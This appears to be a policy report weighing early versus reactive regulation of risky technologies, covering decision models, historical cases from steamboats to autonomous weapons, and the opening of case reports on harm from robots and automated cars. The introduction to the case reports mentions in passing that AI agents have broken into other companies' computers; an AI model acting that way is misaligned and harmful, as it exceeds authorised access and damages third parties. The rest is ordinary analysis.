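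The third row of the table gives a numerical example of Collingridge's dilemma. The warning comes as often as before, but by then the technology is entrenched and the rule costs four times as much, which is just enough to make early action cheaper than waiting.

His remedy also works in this example. Suppose the government could lift the early rule once the technology had proved safe, and the rule had cost only 4 by then. The average cost would be 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2, which is less than the cost of monitoring. A law with an expiry date could achieve this if evidence of safety arrives and the legislature lets the law expire.

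People who disagree about the probability of danger can sometimes still agree on what to do. If the loss is 1,000 and the other figures are those of the original example, the early rule does best on average whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 3%, so someone who puts it at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% should both support the rule. With a loss of 60, the early rule does best only above 36%. Comparing averages treats a small chance of ruin as no worse than a certain loss of the same expected size, so a society that could not recover from losing 1,000 would have a further reason to act early.

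### How fast to adopt a risky technology

Governments can allow a technology for some uses and not others. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but could cause a disaster. They assume that whether the disaster will happen is already fixed but unknown, and that each year without one makes society more confident that it won't. If it does happen, the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become, and some of the sectors using it cannot switch back to what they used before.

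In the version they put numbers to, a sector should adopt the new technology when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the immediate gain, the quality of the new technology minus that of the old. The right side is the expected loss, which multiplies the current belief that a disaster is coming (μ), the yearly rate at which it would arrive (λ), and the chance that the sector could not switch back (η) by the term in brackets. That term is what a trapped sector would lose, which is the old technology's output plus the amount by which the damage δ exceeds the new technology's output. Dividing by the discount rate ρ minus each technology's growth rate g adds up the losses over all future years.

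Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years if one is coming, and a 50% chance that a sector is trapped. The damage in a sector ranges from one to five times its output. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that one is coming falls from 20% to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. With these figures, adoption should start slowly and then accelerate, with only 3% to 5% of sectors having adopted after 20 years. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

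In this model, a technology that grows faster should be adopted more slowly, but only if the damage exceeds what the technology produces. The damage grows along with the technology's capabilities. Fast growth also means that most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses little of the total. Where the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

In this model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on its use could correct this if the government set a separate rate for each sector. A uniform tax would delay adoption everywhere but could not change the order in which sectors adopt, and the first may be the ones that endanger outsiders most. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a fixed date while the others choose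 freely. Under this policy, an online shop could use AI agents years before a nuclear power station could.

They call this policy a regulatory sandbox, but that term usually refers to schemes like those in the EU AI Act, in which companies test systems under official supervision before selling them. Eguiluz and colleagues regard these schemes as an answer to Collingridge's dilemma, because authorities can watch a system in use and stop the test if they see a significant risk.

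Acemoglu and Lensman's model assumes that society learns about a technology's danger as time passes, however few people use it. Gans calls this "lab learning" and doubts that it works for many of the harms that AI might cause. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a chatbot writes essays, but not how schools and students will change once everyone has one. If people learn about such harms only by using the technology, delaying its use postpones the harms but also postpones learning about them.

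His model has two periods. Adoption brings a benefit b, and if the technology is harmful it also causes damage d, which is larger. The more widely people adopt the technology in the first period, the more likely they are to discover the harm before the second. If they can abandon it at that point, full adoption is worthwhile when

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0,

where μ is the chance of harm and δ now stands for the weight given to the second period. The first two terms are the expected result of the trial. The last is the benefit of continuing if the technology proves harmless.

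If the benefit is 1, the damage is 4 and the second period has a weight of 0.9, adoption without learning is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 25%. With learning, the limit rises to about 39%. (Gans's 2024 draft has a sign error in the next step, which would put the limit at 61%.) So even someone who expects the technology to do more harm than good may have reason to try it, provided everyone can stop using it.

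This advice changes when adoption is irreversible. The chance to learn from use then justifies more caution among optimists and more adoption among mild pessimists. With the same numbers and a 20% chance of harm, the best share to adopt in the first period is about 69%, compared with 100% without learning. At a 26% chance of harm, the best choice is a trial covering about 47%, compared with no adoption without learning.

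The two models agree more than their conclusions suggest, because they address different kinds of harm. Gans is mainly concerned with misinformation, lost jobs and disrupted schools, which a country can survive and partly repair. Acemoglu and Lensman are concerned with damage that continues after people decide to stop using the technology. When damage lasts like this, learning about the technology by using it may cause the harm that the learning was supposed to prevent.

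Gans also assumes that the chance of discovering harm rises in direct proportion to adoption, which may overstate the value of large trials. A hundred robotaxis in one city might reveal most of the faults that ten thousand would. If so, a small, closely observed trial would provide nearly as much knowledge while exposing far fewer people to risk. But it would miss effects that depend on scale, such as what happens to a labour market when every employer buys the same software.

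### When companies race

Unlike the previous two models, the one in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes rivals who might overtake a careful developer. Each team in the race either follows safety precautions throughout or ignores them. Precautions cost money and slow a team down, but a team that ignores them may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy has paid best.

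The results depend on the probability of disaster p and the factor s by which cutting corners speeds up a team. When the prize is large and close, two careless teams reach it s times as fast as two careful ones but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Carelessness is therefore better for the teams as a group if s(1 − p) is greater than 1. A single careless team does even better against a careful rival, because it takes the whole prize. Carelessness therefore spreads as long as p is below 1 − 1/(3s), which is well above 1 − 1/s, the point where it becomes bad for the group.

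If cutting corners makes a team 1.5 times as fast, there are three ranges:

| Chance of disaster | Best for the teams as a group | What the teams do | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Carelessness | Cut corners | Lowers welfare |
| 33% to 78% | Safety | Cut corners | Raises welfare |
| Above 78% | Safety | Take precautions | Little or none |

Regulation therefore backfires in the first range, where it slows a race that benefits all the teams. With more than two teams, the middle range grows and the third disappears, because a larger group is more likely to include a team careless enough to win. If the prize is far off, steady income matters more than winning, so careful teams dominate. In some low-risk cases they are too careful, and closer monitoring makes the outcome worse.

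Han and colleagues measure welfare by what the racing teams earn. They also examine disasters whose harm the teams share, but they leave out harm to people outside the race. Their results therefore do not show that governments should tolerate a 30% chance of disaster. At that risk, the benefit of racing is only 5% (1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05), and modest harm to bystanders would cancel it. For a frontier model, whose possible victims are mostly bystanders, the range in which regulation backfires is probably much smaller than in the table.

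The size and permanence of the prize also matter. Politicians and companies often argue that safety rules would let a rival country win. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that leads in AI do not last, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If winning brings only a few months' advantage, the prize is small compared with ordinary income, and companies in the model have much less reason to cut corners. However, even if the average gap is small, the prize could still be large and lasting if the first developer to reach some decisive ability could use it to stay ahead.

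Researchers have begun to test such races on people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), anonymous pairs played rival companies for about ten rounds, choosing safe or unsafe development in each, and the player with the most progress at the end won. Falling behind drove players to choose unsafe development. If real companies behave in the same way, regulators should watch those in second or third place at least as closely as the leader. Laws whose main duties start at $500 million in revenue could miss a struggling competitor that earns less. A short game between strangers is weak evidence about companies with boards and customers, but it does test behaviour that the models assume.

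Races between countries may be less inevitable than this suggests. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead governments to a moratorium on superintelligence. In Han and colleagues' terms, governments would have to believe that the danger to themselves is in the highest range.

### Rules that backfire

A regulator who does not know the chance of disaster cannot tell which range a race is in. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes letting teams pledge to develop safely and punishing only those that break a pledge. The punishment comes from either the rival they deceived or an outside institution. A team that makes no pledge can take risks freely, but teams willing to pledge take precautions only when their rival has pledged too. In simulations, this produced more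 safety in the middle range than punishment alone, without suppressing useful risk-taking where the chance of disaster was low.

This result depends on a penalty for breaking the pledge, which most real pledges have lacked. California's fine for violating a published safety framework is closer to the proposal, but the law requires large developers to publish a framework, so they cannot decline to pledge.

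A weak rule can also reduce safety if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it, for instance into software for hospitals. Each can pay to make the product safer, and they share the revenue, which rises with safety.

In the simplest version, the product's revenue is twice its safety level. Each company receives half of that revenue and pays the square of the safety it adds. The table follows from these assumptions.

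| Rule | Safety added by developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist must reach 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Developer must reach 0.6 and specialist 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Requiring the specialist to reach a minimum safety level of 0.8 makes the final product less safe than the 1.0 it reached without a rule. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.8 whatever happens, so it spends nothing on safety and leaves the specialist to pay. Minimum standards for both companies raise safety and make both richer. Without them, each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half of the resulting revenue, so both do too little.

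This is a good argument against regulating only the uses of AI, as the European Commission first proposed in 2021, at least if the standards are low. It applies less to strict standards. Laufer and colleagues also assume that the regulator can measure safety and that no one dares to break the rule, and neither is true yet for frontier models.

### The numbers nobody has measured

Acemoglu and Lensman based their 20% chance of disaster on a survey in which the median AI expert put the risk of an existential catastrophe at about 10%. They doubled that figure to allow for lesser disasters. Both the survey answers and the doubling are judgments, not measurements. They had no data on the share of sectors that could not switch back, so they assumed half. They acknowledge "a huge amount of uncertainty" about these values, so the 40- and 60-year results illustrate how the model works and are not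 a basis for a timetable.

The race models have the same weakness. Han and colleagues built theirs because data on the AI race were hard to obtain, and no one has since established how much skipping safety work speeds a company up or raises the chance of a disaster. According to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, researchers have made few attempts to quantify what AI regulation would achieve, and most existing models assume that the winner takes everything. The review points out that companies could instead share safety tests, or agree in advance to distribute extraordinary profits.

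The losses from caution are easier to estimate than the benefits. OpenAI and Anthropic could work out roughly how much time and revenue they lost in the pauses of 2026, but nobody can observe the disasters that the pauses may have prevented. The models also treat the chance of disaster as a fixed property of the technology, although better safeguards could lower it. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that if rules can prevent misuse, faster adoption may be best.

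The share of serious harms that give a warning in time is the most useful missing number for a regulator choosing between an early rule and monitoring. Investigators could begin to estimate it by checking how many past accidents followed a near miss and how much time people had to act after the warning.

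## The historical record: technologies regulated before and after disaster

Long before AI, governments had to choose between regulating a new machine, medicine or weapon early and waiting for it to hurt someone. Their experience shows how long lawmakers ignored warnings, what finally made them act and whether their rules worked, though it can't supply the probabilities missing from the decision models.

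| Case | First serious warning | First harm | First binding rule | Deaths in between | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers, US | By 1800, about high-pressure steam | 1816 | 1838 (weak), 1852 (effective) | Over 2,500 by 1848 | Little at first; deaths fell by about a third after 1852 |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, US | 1933, in a bill to reform drug law | 1937 | 1938 | About 100 | Safety evidence required before sale |
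| Thalidomide | 1960, nerve damage | 1956, recognised in 1961 | 1962, in the US | Thousands of infants, nearly all outside the US | Proof that drugs work; fewer new drugs |
| Recombinant DNA | 1971 | None known | 1976, for US-funded laboratories | None known | Unclear |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | 1974 | Ozone loss, reported in 1985 | 1978 in the US, 1987 by treaty | Impossible to count | Ozone layer recovering |
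| Road locomotives, Britain | By 1831 | 1834 | 1861, tightened in 1865 | Few | Slowed light vehicles until 1896 |
| Blinding lasers | 1986 | No confirmed battlefield blindings | 1995 | None known | Few weapons built |
| Autonomous weapons | 2012 | Disputed | No dedicated rule | Unknown | None yet |

### Steamboats and the weak first law

High-pressure engines let American steamboats travel up fast rivers, but their boilers sometimes burst. Congress passed no safety law for 22 years after the first deadly explosion on the western rivers, in 1816. An 1848 government report counted 233 explosions since 1816, which had killed more than 2,500 people.

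Congress passed a steamboat law in July 1838, less than three months after a boiler explosion at Cincinnati killed well over 100 people. The law required boat owners to pay an inspector to check their boilers every six months, but it set no maximum pressure and did not say how to test a boiler. Otherwise, it relied on punishment and lawsuits. Crew members whose negligence killed someone could go to prison for manslaughter, and in a suit for damages the explosion counted as evidence of negligence, which the owner had to rebut.

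The 1838 law was an early test of making lawsuits easier to win, and the European Union's new presumptions about defective products work in a similar way. Explosions continued under the law, but it was not a full test of liability because American courts at the time generally allowed no claim for a person's death, and an explosion could also kill the witnesses.

The law of 1852 required inspectors to test each passenger boat's boilers with water at one and a half times the working pressure, enforce a maximum pressure, and license the engineers and pilots. Nine supervising inspectors oversaw the system. The historian John Burke found that steamboat accidents of all kinds killed about a third fewer people in the eight years after the law than in the eight years before. Better boilers may explain some of the fall, and the law did not prevent the 1865 explosion of the *Sultana*, an overloaded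 steamboat with a hastily patched boiler, which killed more than 1,100 people.

Researchers at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia had spent years testing and bursting boilers, partly with federal money, and had recommended regular pressure tests by 1836. Congress took another sixteen years to pass a law that adopted the recommendation. The delay came about because many members doubted that the government had any business inspecting private property, not because the dangers were poorly understood.

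### Medicines: two disasters and the cost of caution

Congress moved much faster on medicines a century later. In 1937 the Massengill company sold a raspberry-flavoured syrup containing sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison. The syrup killed about 100 people, many of them children. No law had required the company to test it for safety. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize it only because the company called it an "elixir", a name reserved for products containing alcohol.

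Within a year Congress required manufacturers to give the FDA evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. This was reactive regulation, but supporters had pushed for a stronger drug law since 1933, so Congress already had a bill to work from when the deaths made opposition difficult. Other governments and industries can also prepare by drafting a rule before they have the votes to pass it.

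The 1938 law helped prevent a second disaster. Thalidomide, a sedative first sold in West Germany in 1957, damaged more than 10,000 babies whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. In the United States, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey first refused the application in November 1960 and repeatedly told the manufacturer that its evidence of safety was inadequate. Her persistence mattered as well as the law, because a drug could go on sale automatically after 60 days if the FDA did not object. A British report of nerve damage later added to her doubts, but nobody had yet connected the drug with birth defects. American doctors had received samples for trials, and officials counted 17 affected babies in the country.

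Congress responded in 1962 by requiring manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The disaster was about safety, but the effectiveness proposal came out of earlier hearings on drug prices, so public alarm helped pass a rule that addressed a different problem.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the new rule did more harm than good. The number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year in the decade before 1962 to about 16 a year afterwards, and he found little evidence that the missing drugs were mainly useless. The pharmacologist William Wardell described a "drug lag", in which British patients received new medicines years before Americans did.

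Part of the fall in new drugs had other causes. A later comparison found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain, which did not then require proof that drugs worked. Some of the delay also protected patients. Practolol, a heart drug that critics cited as one Americans were missing, turned out to cause severe eye damage, and its manufacturer withdrew it in the mid-1970s. Still, a patient who dies waiting for a good drug is much harder to identify than one poisoned by a bad drug, so officials have more to fear from approving a drug too early than too late.

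Congress later reduced the delay without dropping the tests. Some of the delay had come from a shortage of staff. From 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers with the money, and typical review times fell by about half within a decade.

### Scientists who stopped before anyone was hurt

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. A colleague warned him that the bacterium might escape and spread, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1974 he and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to hold off on the riskiest kinds of experiment.

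Most scientists apparently observed the voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that work could resume under safeguards matched to the risk. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into official guidelines, which specified four levels of laboratory containment and required weakened bacteria for some experiments.

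The NIH could enforce its guidelines only on institutions it funded. A university that ignored them could lose its grants, but private companies had no legal duty to follow them, though they generally said they did. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance that also bound private laboratories. The voluntary pause probably worked because few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on the same funder, and nobody yet had a product to sell.

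No known outbreak has come from this research. The safeguards may have prevented one, but the NIH began relaxing them in 1978 and no known outbreak followed, which suggests that the original fear was exaggerated. James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter. The rules also hindered some researchers. In 1978 a Harvard team racing to produce human insulin had to take its work to a high-security laboratory in England. A rival team working with the company Genentech built the gene from chemicals, a method the guidelines did not restrict, and produced insulin first.

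The guidelines are nonetheless a good example of an early rule that was easy to correct. The NIH could revise them without a vote in Congress, and scientists kept learning about the risk by doing the safer experiments. The government lifted most of the restrictions as evidence of safety accumulated.

### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were popular in refrigerators and spray cans because they did not catch fire or poison people. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but progress on regulation then slowed.

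In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica disappeared each spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, two weeks before an American-led expedition announced strong evidence that chlorine was responsible. They acted after ozone loss had begun, but before scientists had proved its cause and before most of the expected skin cancers, which would have appeared over decades.

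The first version of the Montreal Protocol would not have stopped ozone depletion, because it only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. But it required regular scientific reviews and gave governments a quick way to tighten the limits. Within five years they had agreed to end production in rich countries by 1996. They also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, gave poorer countries more time, and set up a fund to help them pay for substitutes. A handful of large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements.

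Countries have since eliminated about 99% of the controlled chemicals, and scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040. In a simulation published in 2009, two-thirds of the world's ozone disappeared by 2065 without regulation. The main early mistake was choosing some substitutes that proved to be powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those too.

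The scientists at Asilomar and the diplomats at Montreal acted early without trying to write a final rule. The ozone treaty was too weak at first and became stricter over time, while the initially strict DNA guidelines were later relaxed.

### Does the red flag law deserve its reputation?

Opponents of early regulation often cite Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865. It limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. According to the popular story, frightened politicians prevented a British car industry from developing.

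The vehicles covered by the law in 1865 were mostly steam traction engines, not cars. They weighed many tons, damaged roads and bridges, and frightened horses. A steam carriage had also exploded near Glasgow in 1834, killing several people. Faster steam coaches had carried passengers in the 1830s, but high road tolls and competition from railways had put them out of business long before the law passed.

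Karl Benz built his petrol car in Germany only in 1885. Parliament had amended the law in 1878 to make the flag compulsory only where a local authority insisted, but the speed limits and the person walking ahead remained, and they applied equally to light cars and ten-ton engines. Parliament did not exempt light vehicles until 1896, when France already had a flourishing car industry.

The flag law probably delayed British carmaking by several years. It doesn't fully explain Britain's late start, because France also overtook Germany, which had the inventor and no flag law. By the early 1930s Britain was making more cars than France, so the damage wasn't permanent. Parliament's worst mistake was to keep the rule for a decade after the technology had changed. An expiry date, or a definition based on weight, would have avoided most of the harm.

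### The search for false alarms

A few well-known cases cannot show how often early rules turn out to be needless. The European Environment Agency tried to find out in its study of precaution, the first volume of which was published in 2001. Its editors looked for needless rules and asked industry for examples, but found none they considered suitable. The first volume therefore contained only cases in which governments had ignored warnings.

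The European Environment Agency published a second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), partly to fill that gap. In one of its chapters, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that someone had called needless regulation. They searched the literature and interviewed people from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, but most of the cases came from a few books by critics of regulation.

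Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. High confidence meant at least 67%, on a scale borrowed from climate science. To judge the evidence, they looked first at reviews by international bodies, then at reviews by national agencies, and finally at journal articles.

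Only four cases passed. The others went into five categories:

| Category | Why it did not count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk, about a third of the cases | Evidence showed actual danger | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out", another third | Evidence was uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Unregulated alarm | No regulator acted | Measles vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | The activity had other dangers | Hair dyes and certain cancers |
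| Risk traded for risk | Removing one danger would create another | Nitrites in cured meat |

The four false alarms had little in common. In 1971 the American government had farmers plant extra maize because it feared a crop disease would return. The disease did return, but it did far less damage than expected. In 1977 the United States required a cancer warning on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that apparently does not operate in people. American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 and were slow to approve irradiation for other foods, although later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat.

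The fourth was the swine flu campaign of 1976. After a new strain infected soldiers at a New Jersey base and one died, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people got the vaccine before officials stopped the campaign over a link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The epidemic never came. The campaign and the resulting lawsuits cost the public over 200 million dollars.

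The decision still looks defensible given what officials knew then. The 1968 flu pandemic had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the economy 3.9 billion dollars. If the vaccine could have prevented a repeat, spending 200 million dollars on it was worthwhile as long as the chance of a repeat was above about 5%. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Officials rejected this because they thought they could not distribute the vaccine fast enough. In 1957, only about a quarter of the doses had been given before the main outbreaks. The adviser's plan was a form of monitoring, and in this case it would have avoided the injuries.

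Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced", but their evidence does not support so strong a claim. Of the 88 alleged false alarms, 4 met a demanding definition. The share of all precautionary rules that proved needless is unknown, because nobody has compiled a list of them. Even among the 88, the count would rise from 4 to about 33 if every case in the uncertain third had involved regulation and later proved harmless.

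The definition also leaves out much of what critics mean by over-regulation. A very expensive rule against a tiny but real danger would fall under "real risk". Acid rain counted as real because it had damaged some sensitive mountain forests, but that doesn't show whether the rules against it were worth their cost. A ban can also prevent people from gathering evidence that a product is safe, which leaves the question undecided indefinitely.

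The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental regulation, objected on some of these grounds in an article published by Cambridge Network. It called the confidence threshold subjective and the agency's whole report political. It also objected to how the report handled the measles vaccine scare. Hansen and Tickner exclude that scare because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, but parents who believed the scare left their children unprotected. An unfounded alarm can therefore do harm without leading to regulation, and a study of government rules will miss that harm.

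The result is also hard to apply to new technologies, because only one of the four false alarms, food irradiation, involved a technology that regulators held back. The other three were a vaccination campaign, a planting decision and a case that led to a warning label. The study is good evidence that critics of regulation often cite bad examples, but weak evidence about how often banning something new is a mistake.

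### Two attempts to ban a weapon in advance

Governments have tried twice to ban a new kind of weapon under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that 128 countries have joined. Members add protocols to the treaty, each covering one type of weapon and binding only the countries that accept it. They decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal.

Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held four meetings of experts on the subject between 1989 and 1991. In October 1995 governments adopted a protocol against lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It took effect in 1998.

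The ban on blinding laser weapons came early, but China was already selling one, the ZM-87. The manufacturer built only about 22 and stopped production in 2000. The protocol still allows lasers that measure distance or guide bombs, even if they may blind someone by accident, and devices that dazzle people temporarily. By May 2026, 111 countries had joined the protocol.

The second attempt concerns autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Countries agreed in 2013 to begin talks under the convention. On 21 November 2026, they gave a group of government experts two more years to write an "instrument". They left its legal force open, and the experts must recommend in 2028 whether it should become a binding protocol. The mandate says "develop" because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries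 agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

In October a committee of the United Nations General Assembly, which decides by majority, called for negotiations on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to 5, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Around 100 countries supported binding rules at the conference in Geneva, according to Khaama Press, but the conference decides by consensus, so any opponent could block them.

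Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that the person who activates one may not know whom it will strike, or when and where. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and these judgments are hard to build into a machine. If the machine gets one wrong, it may be unclear who is responsible. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), the United Nations human rights office also fears that criminals and armed groups will obtain the weapons. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can predict, and to restrict the rest.

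The United States replies that the laws of war already apply and that nobody has shown a need for new limits. It says autonomy can reduce danger to civilians if armed forces use it well, for instance to make attacks more accurate. In a paper submitted before the conference, it preferred a non-binding document, which countries could apply at once and revise as technology changed. It proposed to finish a first version by the end of 2029. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and then a draft protocol that year, but the agreed mandate provides ten days a year.

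A non-binding document would have the usual strengths and weaknesses of soft law. The strength of the argument about accuracy depends on the weapon. A system that shoots down incoming missiles over the sea may well save lives, while a drone that targets people in a crowded town poses a different risk. The ICRC's proposal reflects this difference, since it would restrict many autonomous weapons without banning them.

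The major military powers had less to lose from banning blinding lasers in 1995 than they would from banning autonomous weapons. This explains the different outcomes better than the consensus rule, which applied in both cases. Blinding lasers were a narrow weapon of doubtful value, and armies feared that their own soldiers and pilots would be blinded. The United States dropped its opposition shortly before the vote. Autonomy could be useful in almost every kind of weapon, and governments are watching armed drones shape the war in Ukraine.

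A ban on autonomous weapons would also be harder to define and check. An inspector can examine a laser to assess what its designers built it to do. But a drone that needs human approval for each strike may look identical to one that does not, and a software update could turn one into the other. Collingridge's dilemma applies here too. Diplomats reached the laser protocol when only a few of the weapons existed, but armed forces have been adding autonomous functions throughout the 13 years of talks.

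The experts at the talks did agree in September on elements of a possible text, including a human chain of command, limits on an operation's duration and area, and a statement that responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine. The ICRC objects that these elements mostly restate existing law. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN head of disarmament, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews.

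Countries that want a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, as governments frustrated by it did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either of those treaties. Such a treaty can still make a weapon disreputable and reduce trade in it, but members may leave if they feel threatened by countries outside it. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced in 2025 that they would leave the landmine treaty because of Russia.

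### Disasters that never happened

The largest gap in the record is that a prevented disaster looks much like one that was never going to happen. At the end of the 1990s, companies and governments spent perhaps 300 billion dollars repairing software that might have misread the year 2000. Very little failed when the date arrived. Engineers involved in the repairs took this as proof that they had worked, while sceptics concluded that the money had been wasted. Some countries that had spent little also had few problems, which supports the sceptics, but those countries often used software that foreign suppliers had already repaired. The European Environment Agency had listed this "millennium bug" as a possible false alarm to examine, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*.

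Researchers can sometimes estimate what would have happened without regulation. Thalidomide was sold in dozens of countries while Kelsey kept it off the American market, so the harm in those countries indicates what American families escaped. Scientists also understood ozone chemistry well enough to simulate a world without the Montreal Protocol. Neither method works for recombinant DNA, because most countries with advanced laboratories adopted similar rules and no reliable model predicts how often experiments without safeguards would have started epidemics.

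The cases people remember are also a poor sample. Explosions and poisonings leave a record of deaths and official inquiries, while a useful invention that a rule discouraged may leave no trace. Early regulation will therefore look better than it is in a history of famous disasters, and worse in a history of failed products and lost industries. The eight cases in the table are well documented and varied, but nobody chose them at random, so counting how many favour early action would be meaningless.

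The effect of a law is also hard to separate from everything else that changed at the time. Boilermakers improved their materials during the 1850s, and drug research became less productive in countries that had not copied the American law. Whether regulation came before or after the harm can also be unclear. The 1938 drug law was a reaction to deaths, but its supporters had started work before those deaths, and the ozone treaty was an early rule about damage that had already begun.

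Finally, steamboats and medicines never killed enough people to threaten society's survival, so Congress could pass a weak law, see it fail and write a better one. Learning from harm in this way is possible only if people survive the first disaster. No historical case can show how well it would work for a technology whose first serious accident might be its worst.

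## Case reports: what followed when robots and AI systems caused harm

An industrial robot first killed a worker in 1979. Since then, automated cars have killed and injured people on public roads, parents have blamed chatbots for their children's suicides, and AI agents have broken into other companies' computers. Officials responded to some cases within days, but in others they took years to make a new rule or never made one. How quickly they responded depended more on whether an agency already had the power to act than on how bad the harm was.

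### Factory robots

On 25 January 1979 Robert Williams climbed into a storage rack at a Ford casting plant in Michigan to fetch parts by hand, and the arm of an automatic retrieval machine struck and killed him. A jury awarded his family $10 million in 1983. The American robot industry published its first safety standard in 1986, but it was voluntary.

The best available count of later deaths is from the United States, which had 41 between 1992 and 2017. Layne compiled it by searching a national census of fatal workplace injuries for robot-related keywords, so it leaves out deaths whose records didn't use those words. There appears to be no comparable worldwide count.

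In June 2016 an assembly line stopped at Ajin USA, a car-parts factory in Alabama. Regina Elsea, aged 20, went into a robot's enclosure with some colleagues to clear the fault, and the robot restarted and fatally crushed her. Since 1989 a federal rule had required employers to cut a machine's power and lock it off before anyone worked inside. Six months after Elsea's death, safety inspectors proposed fines of about $2.5 million against Ajin and two staffing agencies. Ajin pleaded guilty in 2020 to wilfully breaking the rule, and a court ordered it to pay a $500,000 fine and $1 million to her estate. The government wrote no new rule, and probably didn't need one, because the existing rule would have saved her if the company had followed it.

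### Automated cars

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Arizona required no permit for such tests. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days later.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, published its findings 20 months after the crash. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movement each time the classification changed. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid false alarms, and had disabled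 the car's factory-fitted emergency brakes while the computer was driving.

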